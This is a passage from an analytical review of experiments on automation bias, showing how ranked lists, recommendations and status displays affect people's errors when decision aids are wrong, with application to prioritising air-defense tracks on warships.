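The information aid had an advantage only when the aids were more reliable, plausibly because people check a reliable aid less often and so are more likely to miss its rare mistakes. A more reliable aid can still lead to fewer errors after wrong advice. Suppose people choose wrongly after 40% of the mistakes made by an aid that is right 80% of the time, and after 30% of the mistakes made by one that is right 60% of the time. In 100 decisions, the more reliable aid leads to 8 such errors and the less reliable one to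 12.

In *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, Leidheiser (2016) adapted this task for 46 students and 44 adults aged 65 to 75. Participants had to find the closest pair of friendly and enemy units, using the distance to headquarters to break ties. With three friendly and three enemy units, there were nine possible pairs. Participants also watched for a particular call sign in a display that changed every five seconds.

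Leidheiser compared two aids, shown here with invented distances:

| Aid | What the participant sees |
|---|---|
| Unranked list of all nine pairs, sorted by enemy number | Enemy 1: F1 14 km, F2 9 km, F3 12 km; Enemy 2: F1 7 km, F2 11 km, F3 16 km; Enemy 3: F1 13 km, F2 8 km, F3 10 km |
| Ranked list of the top three | 1. F1 and E2, 7 km; 2. F2 and E3, 8 km; 3. F2 and E1, 9 km |

The participant only has to read the top line of the ranked list, but has to compare nine numbers to find the shortest distance in the unranked list.

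Each participant completed 80 trials with each aid, and the aid was wrong in 16 of them. Leidheiser measured complacency, a failure to monitor and verify the machine, as high accuracy when the aid was right combined with low accuracy when it was wrong. Both age groups were more complacent with the ranked list.

This is close to the comparison a designer of a track priority list would want, but the two displays differ in length as well as order, since the ranked list showed only three of the nine pairs. Participants may have relied on it because the best pair came first or because it showed few other pairs. A ranked list of all nine pairs would have distinguished between these explanations.

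The measure also combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. Suppose accuracy on the unranked list is 85% when the aid is right and 65% when it is wrong, while on the ranked list it is 95% and 65%. The gap grows from 20 to 30 points because the ranked list helps people more when it is right, but they make no more errors when it is wrong. Measuring how often people follow a wrong ranking requires looking at the wrong-advice trials separately.

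The effect on each list also depends on the kind of fault. If the aid in the table has the correct distances but sorts them badly, the unranked list isn't affected, because it doesn't show which pair is best. But if the aid mistakenly gives the distance between F1 and E2 as 17 km, both lists are misleading. The ranked list omits the correct pair and puts F2 and E3 at the top. The unranked list still includes the correct pair, but with the wrong distance, so a participant who trusts the numbers will also choose F2 and E3. Only someone who checks the map will notice the mistake.

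### How consistent is the effect?

Textor calls the general pattern the *lumberjack effect*, a name that suggests taller trees have farther to fall. The more of a decision a machine takes over, the more it helps when it is right and the more harm it does when it is wrong.

*Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016) found that the effect of wrong advice depended on both the amount of automation and the person's working memory, the ability to hold and use information briefly. According to Leidheiser, the study showed that faulty advice harmed people with high capacity less as the amount of support increased. In his own experiment, however, working memory capacity did not predict complacency. A memory test would therefore be a doubtful way to decide which officers can safely use a ranked list.

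The evidence on age is also mixed. Textor (2020), in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults’ Performance*, notes that an earlier experiment by Pak and colleagues found no loss of performance among older adults when the aid failed. She suggests three possible reasons: the workload was low enough for people to recover easily, the aids did not take over enough of the decision, and the military setting was unfamiliar.

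Textor moved the task to a taxi-dispatch office, added an aid with a higher degree of automation, and varied the workload. Both younger and older participants were less accurate when the aid was wrong, but only under a low workload. This casts doubt on her first explanation, since a low workload should have made the effect harder to find. It also suggests that a busy crew may not always be more vulnerable to wrong advice than a quiet one. People under a high workload may have already made so many mistakes with correct advice that wrong advice made less difference.

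### A single recommendation in the same kind of task

*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) used a similar targeting task with 100 adults aged 18 to 28. This version had six friendly artillery units and three enemy units, and participants had ten seconds per decision. The aid showed one pairing, such as "E2-A3". Participants could accept it, choose another, or click a button to see the distances between the recommended units and headquarters.

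The researchers had selected the participants for two versions of a gene involved in brain chemistry, with 50 people in each group. Averaging the two groups gives these results:

| Condition | Decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 50 | 83.2% |
| Aid always right | 50 | 93.8% |
| Aid right 80% of the time | 200 | 88.8% |

Even with an aid that was wrong one time in five, people made about a third fewer errors than without one. Practice may explain some of this gain, because everyone worked without the aid first.

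The last row combines 160 decisions with correct advice and 40 with wrong advice. The paper shows these separately only in a chart, but the averages allow an estimate. If people were as accurate after correct advice in this condition as when the aid was always right, their error rate after wrong advice was about 31%, compared with 17% without the aid.

This estimate is sensitive to the assumption. If accuracy after correct advice was one percentage point higher than assumed, accuracy after wrong advice would have to be four points lower to give the same average. But accuracy after wrong advice must have been at least about 44%, because otherwise even perfect accuracy on the other trials would leave the overall average too low. So people avoided the error on a large share of the trials with wrong advice, even with only ten seconds to decide.

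On the same assumption, operators would make about 11 errors in 100 decisions with the aid, six when its advice was wrong and five when it was correct. Without the aid, they would make about 17. The aid reduces total errors, but more than half of the errors made with it occur in the one case in five where its advice is wrong. If those cases are also the dangerous ones, such as an airliner that looks like an attacker, fewer total errors may not be an improvement.

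Correct advice raises accuracy by about 10.6 points and wrong advice lowers it by about 14.7, which suggests that the aid would neither raise nor lower accuracy overall if it were right about 58% of the time. This estimate treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that people would rely on a worse aid just as much. They might rely on it less. Leidheiser cites earlier research suggesting that people will depend on an imperfect aid once its reliability is above roughly 70%.

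Participants took longer to decide when the advice was wrong, which suggests that at least some of them noticed a problem and tried to resolve it. In the Tomahawk experiment, decision times were similar for right and wrong rankings. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in decision times to the display. For example, each participant in this experiment received 40 wrong recommendations, compared with at most one in the Tomahawk experiment.

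The order of the conditions may have encouraged people to trust the aid. Although the researchers had told them that the advice was "highly but not perfectly reliable", everyone made 50 decisions with perfect advice just before the first wrong recommendation.

One genetic group checked the recommendations more often and had a lower error rate after wrong advice. By the same calculation, its rate was about 26%, compared with 36% for the other group. Associations between a single gene and behavior often fail to replicate, so the genetic explanation is uncertain. The difference in checking is more relevant to display design, because designers can make recommendations easier to check. The button in this experiment was of limited use because it showed the distances for the recommended pair but not for any better one.

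### Pilots and a poor computer-generated route

Experienced professionals also follow poor advice, though much less often than good advice. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to choose routes around storms. Ten had to sketch their own routes on a map, and the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route that met limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these functions, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

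All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order:

| Case | Computer's route | Sketched only | Could ask for a route | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable, but close to the storm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | Better than the main alternative | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | Poor | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | Slightly faster, but less cautious | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

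The numbers show how many pilots chose the computer's route or, in cases 2 and 4, went around the storm on the same side.

In case 2, the automatic suggestion helped. Four of the pilots who sketched their own routes went south of the storm, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. Every pilot with an automatic suggestion took the more efficient northern route.

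Case 3 tested how pilots responded to a bad suggestion. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed an eastern route that ran between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged, and very close to where the forecast placed an intense storm. Four of the ten pilots who received this suggestion chose that route, compared with one of the ten who had only the sketching tool.

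A difference of three pilots is weak evidence (Fisher's exact test, *p* = .30), and the 95% confidence interval for the 4-in-10 acceptance rate is about 12% to 74%. The pilots' comments and actions are more informative than the rate. Nine of the ten pilots with an automatic suggestion explored more than one general direction in detail instead of simply accepting the first route on the screen. Five of those who sketched their routes also explored more than one direction in detail.

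Several pilots worked out a western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight, and rejected it. They accepted the recommended eastern route by default, without giving the same attention to the uncertainty in its forecast. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Counting how many people look at an alternative can therefore overstate how well they have checked the recommendation.

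The computer suggested the eastern route when the limits allowed no turbulence or rain, and the western route when they allowed light turbulence and rain. The automatic version used the strict limits by default. A display listing the best route under each setting would have included the better one, but the experiment does not show how pilots would have responded to such a list.

Some pilots made poor plans even when the computer had not suggested a route. In case 3, one pilot who had only the sketching tool flew around the entire storm to the east, using 24% more fuel than the western route required. Another pilot chose the poor eastern route.

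### Advice about the situation or about the action

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared aids that only describe the situation with aids that recommend a response, using 27 pilots in a flight simulator. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where ice was on the aircraft, and nine had a command display that recommended what to do about it.

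*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that each pilot flew 20 approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Pilots usually recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tailplane stall by raising it, so a pilot who acts on the wrong diagnosis can make the stall worse.

The two aids were right 70% of the time. Pilots performed better with either aid than with no aid when its information was correct, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information reduced performance most with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

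If the 70% applied to all the approaches, each pilot flew only about six with wrong information. With nine pilots in each group, one or two unusually good or bad pilots could change the result considerably. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a wrong command removes a step in which the pilot might catch the mistake. A pilot given wrong status information has to work out a response, and may notice other signs of the mistake while doing so.

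Bragg and colleagues suggest that command displays may suit urgent problems where any delay is dangerous, and status displays may suit situations with more time or more severe consequences for a wrong action. Air defense often involves both urgency and severe consequences. A crew may have less than a minute to stop a missile, and a wrong engagement may destroy an airliner.

Crocoll and Coury (1990) had already made a similar comparison in *Status or Recommendation*, using an air-defense task in which participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. The aid gave status information, a recommendation, or both. Wrong advice did more harm when participants received a recommendation than when they received only status information. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a warship's problem, but it tested advice about one aircraft at a time. It supports caution about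 displays that recommend engaging a target, but it doesn't show that an unranked list of tracks is better than a ranked one.

### Does familiarity with AI make a difference?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) also used an aircraft identification task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, to study how experience with AI affects people's willingness to take its advice in a national security setting. People with the least experience were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which leveled off among people with the most extensive backgrounds in AI.

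This finding suggests that a short introduction to a new aid might move some users from distrust to excessive trust instead of protecting them. But the study compared people who already had different amounts of experience, so other differences between them could explain part of the pattern. The participants were also members of the public, and the pattern may differ among naval officers, who may know a great deal about aircraft even if they know little about AI.

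The sample is far larger than in the other experiments, which makes it better suited to studying differences between people. The experiment can't show how priority order affects decisions, because participants received advice about an aircraft's identity, not a ranked set of options.

### Comparing the results

The table compares the experiments. It includes the Tomahawk experiment because it also used a ranking, although its harder task may explain some of the errors. Skitka's study of a monitoring aid involved no ranking, but it gives the clearest count of how often participants followed wrong instructions.

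| Study | Task and participants | Reliability of the aid | What the aid showed | Result when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovira and colleagues | Targeting; 18 people | 60% or 80% | Unranked information, or decision support from an ordered list to a single choice | At 80%, a greater loss of accuracy with all forms of decision support than with information |
| Leidheiser | Targeting; 46 students and 44 older adults | 80% | Unranked list of nine, or ranked list of three | More complacency with the ranked list |
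| Cummings and Guerlain | Tomahawk retargeting; 64 students | Right for half the students | Ranking by shaded circles | Lower accuracy than with a right ranking |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Targeting; 100 young adults | 80% | Single recommendation | About 31% errors (estimate), against 17% without an aid |
| Layton and colleagues | Flight planning; 30 airline pilots | Poor in one of four cases | Single route, automatic or on request | 4 of 10 accepted the automatic suggestion; 1 of 10 chose the route unaided |
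| Sarter and Schroeder | Flight in icing; 27 pilots | 70% | Single diagnosis or single command | Worse than no aid, especially with commands |
| Crocoll and Coury | Aircraft identification and engagement | Imperfect | Status, recommendation, or both | A greater loss with recommendations than with status alone |
| Skitka | Simulated flight; 80 students, half with the aid | 94% for its instructions | Single instruction | 65% of wrong instructions followed |
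| Horowitz and Kahn | Aircraft identification; 9,000 adults | Sometimes wrong | Single identification | Reliance varied with experience of AI |

Textor's taxi-dispatch experiment doesn't fit neatly into the table because it found a loss at one level of workload and not at the other.

The rates of 31%, 40% and 65% can't be compared directly as measures of how readily people trust an aid, because the studies counted different things. Skitka's 65% is the share of wrong instructions that students followed, Layton and colleagues' 40% is the share of pilots who chose one poor route, and the targeting task's 31% includes every kind of wrong choice. Workload also differed. Skitka's students had other work to do while the aid monitored the gauges, whereas participants in the targeting task had little to do except make the decision.

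Only the first three rows involve ranked lists. The results consistently show that people can do worse when a ranking is wrong, but none of these experiments measured how often an experienced officer would start with the wrong track, notice the mistake, and move on. In most of them, the first choice was also the final one. An officer who opens the top track on a priority list can still decide it is harmless, which loses time but avoids a wrong engagement.

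In most of these experiments, the aid was also wrong far more often than any navy would accept. If an aid is wrong in 1% of cases and an officer uses it for 20 decisions on each watch, the officer will see a wrong recommendation about once every five watches. A participant in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues saw 40 in a single session. Participants therefore had much more practice at catching mistakes, and an officer who has not seen the aid fail for weeks may well follow wrong recommendations more often than they did.

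## Is it the rank itself that stops people checking?

Suppose an officer treats the top-ranked track, 2063, as hostile when it is really an airliner. There are at least four possible explanations. The officer may have anchored on the top rank, or may have stopped searching once 2063 seemed suspicious enough and never reached track 2041. The officer may have trusted the aid and assumed the ranking was well founded. Or the officer may have relied on the aid sensibly, knowing that it is nearly always right and that checking takes time needed for other tracks.

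A single wrong choice fits all four. They differ in what else an experimenter should see:

| Explanation | Choices | Time | Data opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Favor the top item even if people know the order is random | Normal, or longer when later data conflict | All of it, but conflicting data change the judgment too little |
| Reduced search | Miss good options that are low on the list | Short, with little spent on low items | Mostly data on the top item |
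| Trust in the source | Follow the recommended item wherever it appears | Short, whether the advice is right or wrong | Little that could contradict the machine |
| Sensible reliance | Follow the aid less when it is less reliable or an error would cost more | Longer when the stakes are higher | More when an error is likely or costly |

More than one of these explanations can also apply at once. An officer who trusts the machine will probably search less, and if the trust is justified, the shorter search may be sensible.

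### Moving an item without changing it

The most direct way to test the effect of rank is to move an item up or down the list while changing nothing else. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) did this with fingerprints in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*. A computer searches a database for prints similar to one from a crime scene and lists them, most similar first. An examiner then compares them with the crime-scene print and decides whether any came from the same finger.

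The researchers slipped 3,680 such lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners, an average of 160 lists each. Each list contained 15 comparisons, for a total of 55,200. The researchers varied where the matching print appeared, so its position no longer indicated how similar it was.

The right print's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or wrongly called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to identify the wrong person's print when it was at the top, and sometimes did so even though the right print was further down the same list.

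Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, add that the examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. This suggests that they needed less evidence to accept the top print than a lower one. More careful inspection could explain the extra true matches, but it should have reduced the false ones.

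The total of 55,200 comparisons suggests that the examiners gave a verdict on every candidate. If they did, stopping at the first apparent match can't explain the extra false matches at the top of the list. Stopping early could produce that pattern even if examiners applied the same standard throughout. Suppose the true match is equally likely to be in any of 15 places, and an examiner recognizes it 90% of the time. The examiner always checks a lookalike in first place, but reaches one in last place only after missing the true match, which happens 10% of the time. The lookalike in first place is therefore ten times as likely to cause a false match.

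A lower standard for the top print may also be reasonable. Suppose that in ordinary casework the top candidate is the true match in 50% of searches and the tenth candidate in 1%. An examiner then sees a resemblance that is 100 times as likely between prints from the same finger as between prints from different fingers. The chance of a match is about 99% for the top candidate but only about 50% for the tenth. Years of casework could teach an examiner to treat the two differently. That habit would lead to errors in the experiment, which broke the link between position and similarity.

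But this calculation is valid only if the rank and the resemblance are separate evidence, and they mostly aren't. The computer ranked the print first because of its resemblance, and the examiner then counts much of that resemblance again. An officer can make the same error. If track 2063 ranks first because it is low and closing fast, its rank adds no reason for suspicion beyond its altitude and speed.

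Reordering the list does not separate position from trust, because examiners who are accustomed to ranked lists would take the top place as the computer's recommendation. Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment has a similar limit, because the top place always came with the highest score. They showed 149 people recruited online a photograph of a robber and three candidate faces supposedly found by a facial recognition program. The program's confidence scores were always 98, 90 and 84, in that order, and the researchers shuffled which face got which score.

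Participants rated the face scored 98 as most like the robber, at 4.21 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.58 and 3.20 for the other two. But they accused the three faces about equally often. Of the 110 who picked somebody, 34.5% chose the face scored 98, 31.8% the face scored 90 and 33.6% the face scored 84. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.5% is roughly 26% to 43%, so a moderate effect is possible but a very large one is unlikely.

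This looks more like anchored perception than deference to a machine, because people who deferred would have chosen the face with the highest score. But the participants may not have been paying much attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on six simple statements about what they had seen. They also weren't examiners, and nothing was at stake.

### Are fingerprints anything like aircraft?

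Fingerprint examiners and air-defense operators both work through a list that a computer has sorted by score, and most of the items are harmless. A very large fingerprint database is likely to contain someone else's print that closely resembles the one from the crime scene, and an airliner descending toward a ship can look much like an attacker.

Fingerprint examiners have much more time than officers using a ranked threat list. According to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023), examiners typically compare the top 10 to 20 candidates, and can mark up the print differently and search again if they find nothing. Their managers may press them to get through more cases in a day, but the print doesn't change while they examine it. An officer has minutes or seconds, and a different track may be at the top of the list by the time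 the officer has read the first line.

A position effect would also have different consequences in the two tasks. A fingerprint examiner is looking for one person, so a false match at the top can end the search. Several tracks can be dangerous at once, and an officer who starts with a harmless one can still go on to the next. The findings of Dror and colleagues therefore bear more on whether an officer judges the top track hostile than on where the officer looks first. Officers can also find a track that the list ranks too low, because it is still on the map and a crew member may mention it, while examiners have no similar map of a database.

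A second examiner normally verifies an identification, as a second officer might on a ship. Gibb and Riemen warn that the first examiner can spoil this check by passing on an opinion with the case, such as that it is an easy identification. They also doubt that everyone would dare to contradict a respected senior colleague. On a warship, the person checking will often know both the machine's ranking and a superior's view of it.

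### The order of evidence

Experiments with air-defense officers have also found order effects, but these came from the sequence in which the officers received information. Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, gave Patriot officers the same information in different sequences on the simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the sequence changed how the officers identified aircraft and which engagement actions they took.

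Adelman explains in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a talk on the Patriot research, that earlier information dominates when the crew can explain the latest information away (a *primacy* effect), and the latest information dominates when they can't (a *recency* effect). The effect appeared in two-person teams as well as in individuals, so adding a second person doesn't remove it.

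Suppose an aircraft gives a friendly identification signal and then strays out of its assigned corridor. The crew may decide that the pilot is lost or the aircraft is damaged, and continue to regard it as a friend. If the aircraft strays first, the crew may already regard it as hostile when the friendly signal arrives, and suspect that the enemy is faking the signal. Both are reasonable explanations of the same evidence.

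These experiments varied the order of evidence about an aircraft, not the order of aircraft on a list, so they suggest when officers might judge the top track more harshly but don't show that they do. A high rank is often the first thing an officer learns about a track, and Adelman's account implies that the officer would keep seeing the track as a threat whenever the data that follow can be explained away. This is often possible in air defense, where a climbing aircraft may be a departing airliner or an attacker gaining height. Liebhaber and Feher's participants found such an explanation for about a third of the unexpected data they saw.

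### What people look at before they accept advice

People's choices alone don't show whether they checked a machine's advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded every reading that people opened before they accepted a machine's diagnosis. The 56 participants, all engineering students, ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and had to find faults and order the right repairs. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds.

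Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had one of three aids. All three diagnosed the fault, and two also recommended actions or carried them out. The aid was right about 18 faults in a row and wrong about the next one. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. To judge how well the students checked, the researchers had worked out beforehand which readings were necessary to confirm each diagnosis.

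While the aid was working properly, the students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share stayed stable over time. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which was a sensible way to save effort. They checked less thoroughly when checking was harder. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart.

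Even so, 18 of the 42 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong (Fisher's exact test, *p* = .02), so the fault was not especially hard to find. Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the necessary readings, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

Reduced search can therefore explain at most seven of the 18 errors. The time students spent on each reading helps explain the rest. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual, presumably because something didn't fit. Those who missed it spent about as long as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues conclude that these students checked the readings without taking in the numbers. An anchored student who noticed the conflict and struggled to reconcile it should have slowed down.

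That is an inference from averages, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked each student what they had opened and what it showed. The answers suggested three explanations for the same error. Some students hadn't looked at everything, some had looked but couldn't report what they saw, and some could report the contradiction but had knowingly followed the machine anyway.

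The mix of routes varies between studies. In two earlier experiments by the same group, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had checked too little. Eye tracking of fingerprint examiners also points to incomplete checks. In *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data* (2021), Busey, Heise and colleagues recorded 121 examiners making 1,444 difficult comparisons. When examiners missed an identification that most of their colleagues made, they had typically spent less time and looked at fewer regions of the prints. The shorter look may have caused the miss, or the examiner may have given up early because the print looked hopeless.

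*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* similarly reports that people who look up more drug references follow wrong advice less often, but that some still follow it after opening the information that contradicts it. A log of which tracks an officer has opened would therefore be a useful measure of how well the officer checked, but would tend to overstate it.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) reports another process-control task in which, after several trials with perfect advice, one group suddenly got no advice and another got wrong advice. Those without advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. If the aid had only made people less attentive, both failures should have hurt them about equally, so the content of the advice also led people toward the error. The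 comparison slightly understates the harm of missing advice, because people could see that the advice was gone, while an officer has no such warning when one dangerous track is missing from a list that otherwise looks full.

Trust in an aid may also be specific to one of its functions. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training and only told the others that failures could happen. Those who had experienced the misses watched more carefully for faults that the alarm might not report, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no better than the others and followed wrong ones as often. By analogy, an officer who has seen an aid lose tracks might scan the map for missing ones and still accept the order of those on the list.

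People also seem to demand more evidence to disagree with a machine than to agree with it. Günzler and Manzey's *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems* describes evidence that people will act on an alarm while still slightly unsure, but want certainty before they ignore one. This may be good judgment when the danger is a missile, but when the only response is to shoot, an operator could fire on an airliner because they aren't certain the alarm is wrong.

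### When is it worth checking?

Experimenters usually count a person who accepts wrong advice without checking as biased. A simple calculation shows when that is fair. Let *r* be the aid's reliability, *d* the chance that a check catches an error, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *c* the cost of the delay. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *r*) × *L*. With a check, it is (1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*) × *L* + *c*. Checking pays when it lowers the total, which happens when

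(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

If *d* = 0.6, *L* = 100 and *c* = 2, then at a reliability of 0.95 the left side is 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3, which is more than *c*, so checking is worthwhile. At 0.98 the left side is 1.2, so checking is no longer worthwhile. The two sides are equal at a reliability of about 0.967. An officer who stopped checking an aid that was right 98% of the time would sometimes miss an error but would still be making the better choice on average.

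Whether checking is worthwhile depends heavily on what the officer is about to do. If the next step is to fire at what may be an airliner, and the loss from a mistake is therefore set at 10,000, checking is worthwhile up to a reliability of 99.97%. If a missile may hit the ship during the check and the loss from delay rises to 500, checking is worthwhile only below about 91.7%. When the officer is only deciding which track to open first, a mistake wastes a few seconds, and verifying the order could easily take longer. An officer can therefore reasonably start at the top of the list without checking the ranking, though firing on that basis would be quite unreasonable.

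Checking also takes time the officer could have spent on something else. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often rely on flawed aids to save mental effort for other tasks. If an officer with 14 tracks spends ten seconds confirming the first, nobody may be watching the other 13 during that time.

An average reliability can be misleading here. Suppose the aid makes two errors in 100 decisions, with 1.5 of them expected among ten ambiguous tracks and 0.5 among 90 clear ones. With the same values for *d*, *L* and *c* as in the first example, the totals per 100 decisions are:

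| Policy | Errors left | Loss from errors | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 2.0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Check every track | 0.8 | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| Check only the ambiguous tracks | 1.1 | 110 | 20 | 130 |

Never checking is better than checking every track, but checking only the ten ambiguous tracks is better than either. An officer who never checks can therefore still be criticized if there was some way to tell which tracks were ambiguous.

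The rule can also be applied to the experiments. In the life-support study, the aid was wrong about one fault in 19. Of the students who opened every necessary reading, 11 missed the error and at most 24 caught it, so a full check worked at most 69% of the time. A wrong repair order wasted the minute spent on the repair, plus the time to diagnose the fault again. If that comes to 100 seconds, a check saved less than four seconds on average, and opening and reading two to four hidden values probably took longer. If only time mattered, the students could sensibly have skipped the checks, but they were told not to, and a real crew would care about more than time.

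But most of them did check. The 11 students who opened everything and noticed nothing wrong did all the work of checking without benefiting from it, so sensible reliance doesn't describe them well. It also doesn't excuse Skitka's students, who thought their aid was wrong about 18% of the time and had the correct reading on the same screen. By their own estimate, a glance at it was well worth the effort.

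The calculation treats *d* as fixed, which probably overrates reliable aids, because people who almost never find an error may get worse at spotting one. If *d* falls from 0.6 to 0.3 at a reliability of 0.95, the left side drops from 3 to 1.5 and checking is no longer worthwhile. An officer could then be right to stop checking, but only because the checks had become so poor.

### Targeteers who argued with the list

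People don't always accept a ranking. In *User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems*, Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin (1989) gave eight US Air Force targeting specialists, who averaged 4.8 years' experience in targeting, a list of enemy airbases ranked by a simulated expert system. The system ranked the bases by how many enemy flights it estimated an attack would prevent for each friendly flight required. For each of three days, the specialists had to explain why the top three bases ranked where they did.

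They typically worked out their own answer first, compared it with the machine's, and then looked for the reason for any difference. Thinking aloud, they said they would have chosen another target, or didn't see why a certain base ranked so high. Some rejected the criterion itself. One thought friendly forces should do as much damage as possible, and others wanted to hit command centers at once because the enemy depended on them so heavily. All agreed that a user should treat such a list as one source of information among several.

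Anchoring and deference were evidently not inevitable for these people. They had years of practice, firm opinions and up to two hours, and their task was to explain the list, which tends to prompt questions. An officer with three minutes and an instruction to defend the ship is in a different position. The researchers call their results "only suggestive".

Tolcott and colleagues also counted how often each participant consulted the tables behind the system's scores. Participants who had the data laid out in large matrices consulted these tables 153 times in total. Those who had maps and separate sheets for each base did so 46 times, but one person accounted for 43 of those. Consulting the tables more often didn't lead to better explanations. Of the four people who used them most, two had the best scores for identifying the factors behind the ranking and two had the worst.

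The list also contained a flaw that the researchers noticed only after they had scored the answers. Within each base, the system gave high priority to attacking aircraft parked in the open even when there were only one or two, which no reasonable planner would do. One remark they quote from the sessions is "I would always hit unsheltered aircraft." A targeteer with that habit could have worked out an answer independently, made the same mistake as the system, and seen no discrepancy when comparing the two answers.

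## Are unranked lists, categories or probabilities better?

A designer who worries that a ranked list will sway users' choices can show the same scores as labels, percentages or bars, or leave the scores out. *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993) compared all of these options. People decided fastest with high, medium and low labels, but no format significantly changed what they chose.

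Forty-five US Air Force pilots and 45 students worked through ten pictures of a cockpit display and then six written driving problems, choosing among three options each time. A simulated expert system rated the options, and each participant saw only one format. In one problem, a driver who was running late had only four gallons of gas. The system rated a two-lane highway at 63%, a freeway that would take 4.2 gallons at 25%, and a slow main road at 12%.

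| Format | Mean decision time |
|---|---|
| High, medium or low | 10.0 s |
| Ranks (1, 2 or 3) | 12.3 s |
| No rating shown | 12.9 s |
| Bars | 14.0 s |
| Percentages | 14.7 s |

Labels were significantly faster than every other format. Ranks were significantly faster than percentages, but not than showing no rating at all.

The advantage of labels over no rating is weakest for the people and the task closest to air defense. Labels significantly sped up students and the driving task, but not pilots or the cockpit task. In the cockpit task, percentages and bars made people significantly slower than no rating did. Pilots using labels in the cockpit task still had the lowest average time of any group, 8.7 seconds, so the direction of the effect is at least consistent.

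The statistics also overstate how certain these differences are. After dropping 15 answers, Endsley and Kiris analyzed 1,425 from 90 people. Their analysis has 1,405 error degrees of freedom, so it treated each answer as if it came from a different person. But each person worked on 16 problems, and a slow reader is slow on all of them. A rough correction divides the *F* value for format, 13.99, by 1 + 15*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between two decision times from the same person. With this correction, the overall effect of format stays significant only if *ρ* is below about 0.3. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 4.7-second gap between labels and percentages probably stays significant, but the 2.9-second gap between labels and no rating doesn't.

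### Why the choices didn't change

In the cockpit task, students did not choose the best option 42.0% of the time, and pilots 23.0%. In the driving task, the rates were 8.8% for students and 4.6% for pilots. People who could see the system's ratings did not pick its top option significantly more often than people who couldn't.

This is surprising in the students' case, because they knew nothing about air combat and could have just picked the option with the highest rating. Endsley and Kiris suspect that the students were guessing, either because they distrusted the system or because they didn't care about the result. But pure guessing among three options would miss the best one 67% of the time, so the students must have had some help from the picture or the ratings.

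The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. If the groups were the same size, there were about 180 answers per format in the cockpit task. The margin of error on a difference between two formats would then be about ten percentage points, even if the answers were independent.

A more serious limit is that the system never gave wrong advice. Endsley and Kiris counted its top option as the best one, so any disagreement with it counted as an error. The experiment therefore can't show whether labels or percentages would protect an officer from a wrong recommendation better than ranks would. The scenes were also static, so nobody had to notice a rating change.

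The options may not have been listed in rank order either. In the driving problem above, the 63% option was in the middle of the three, so the rank format probably put a number beside each option without sorting them, much as the circles in the Tomahawk matrix marked the best missile without moving its row. A sorted list should be quicker to read, because nobody has to look for the "1", but it may also make people favor the top option because of its position.

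### When the top two nearly tie

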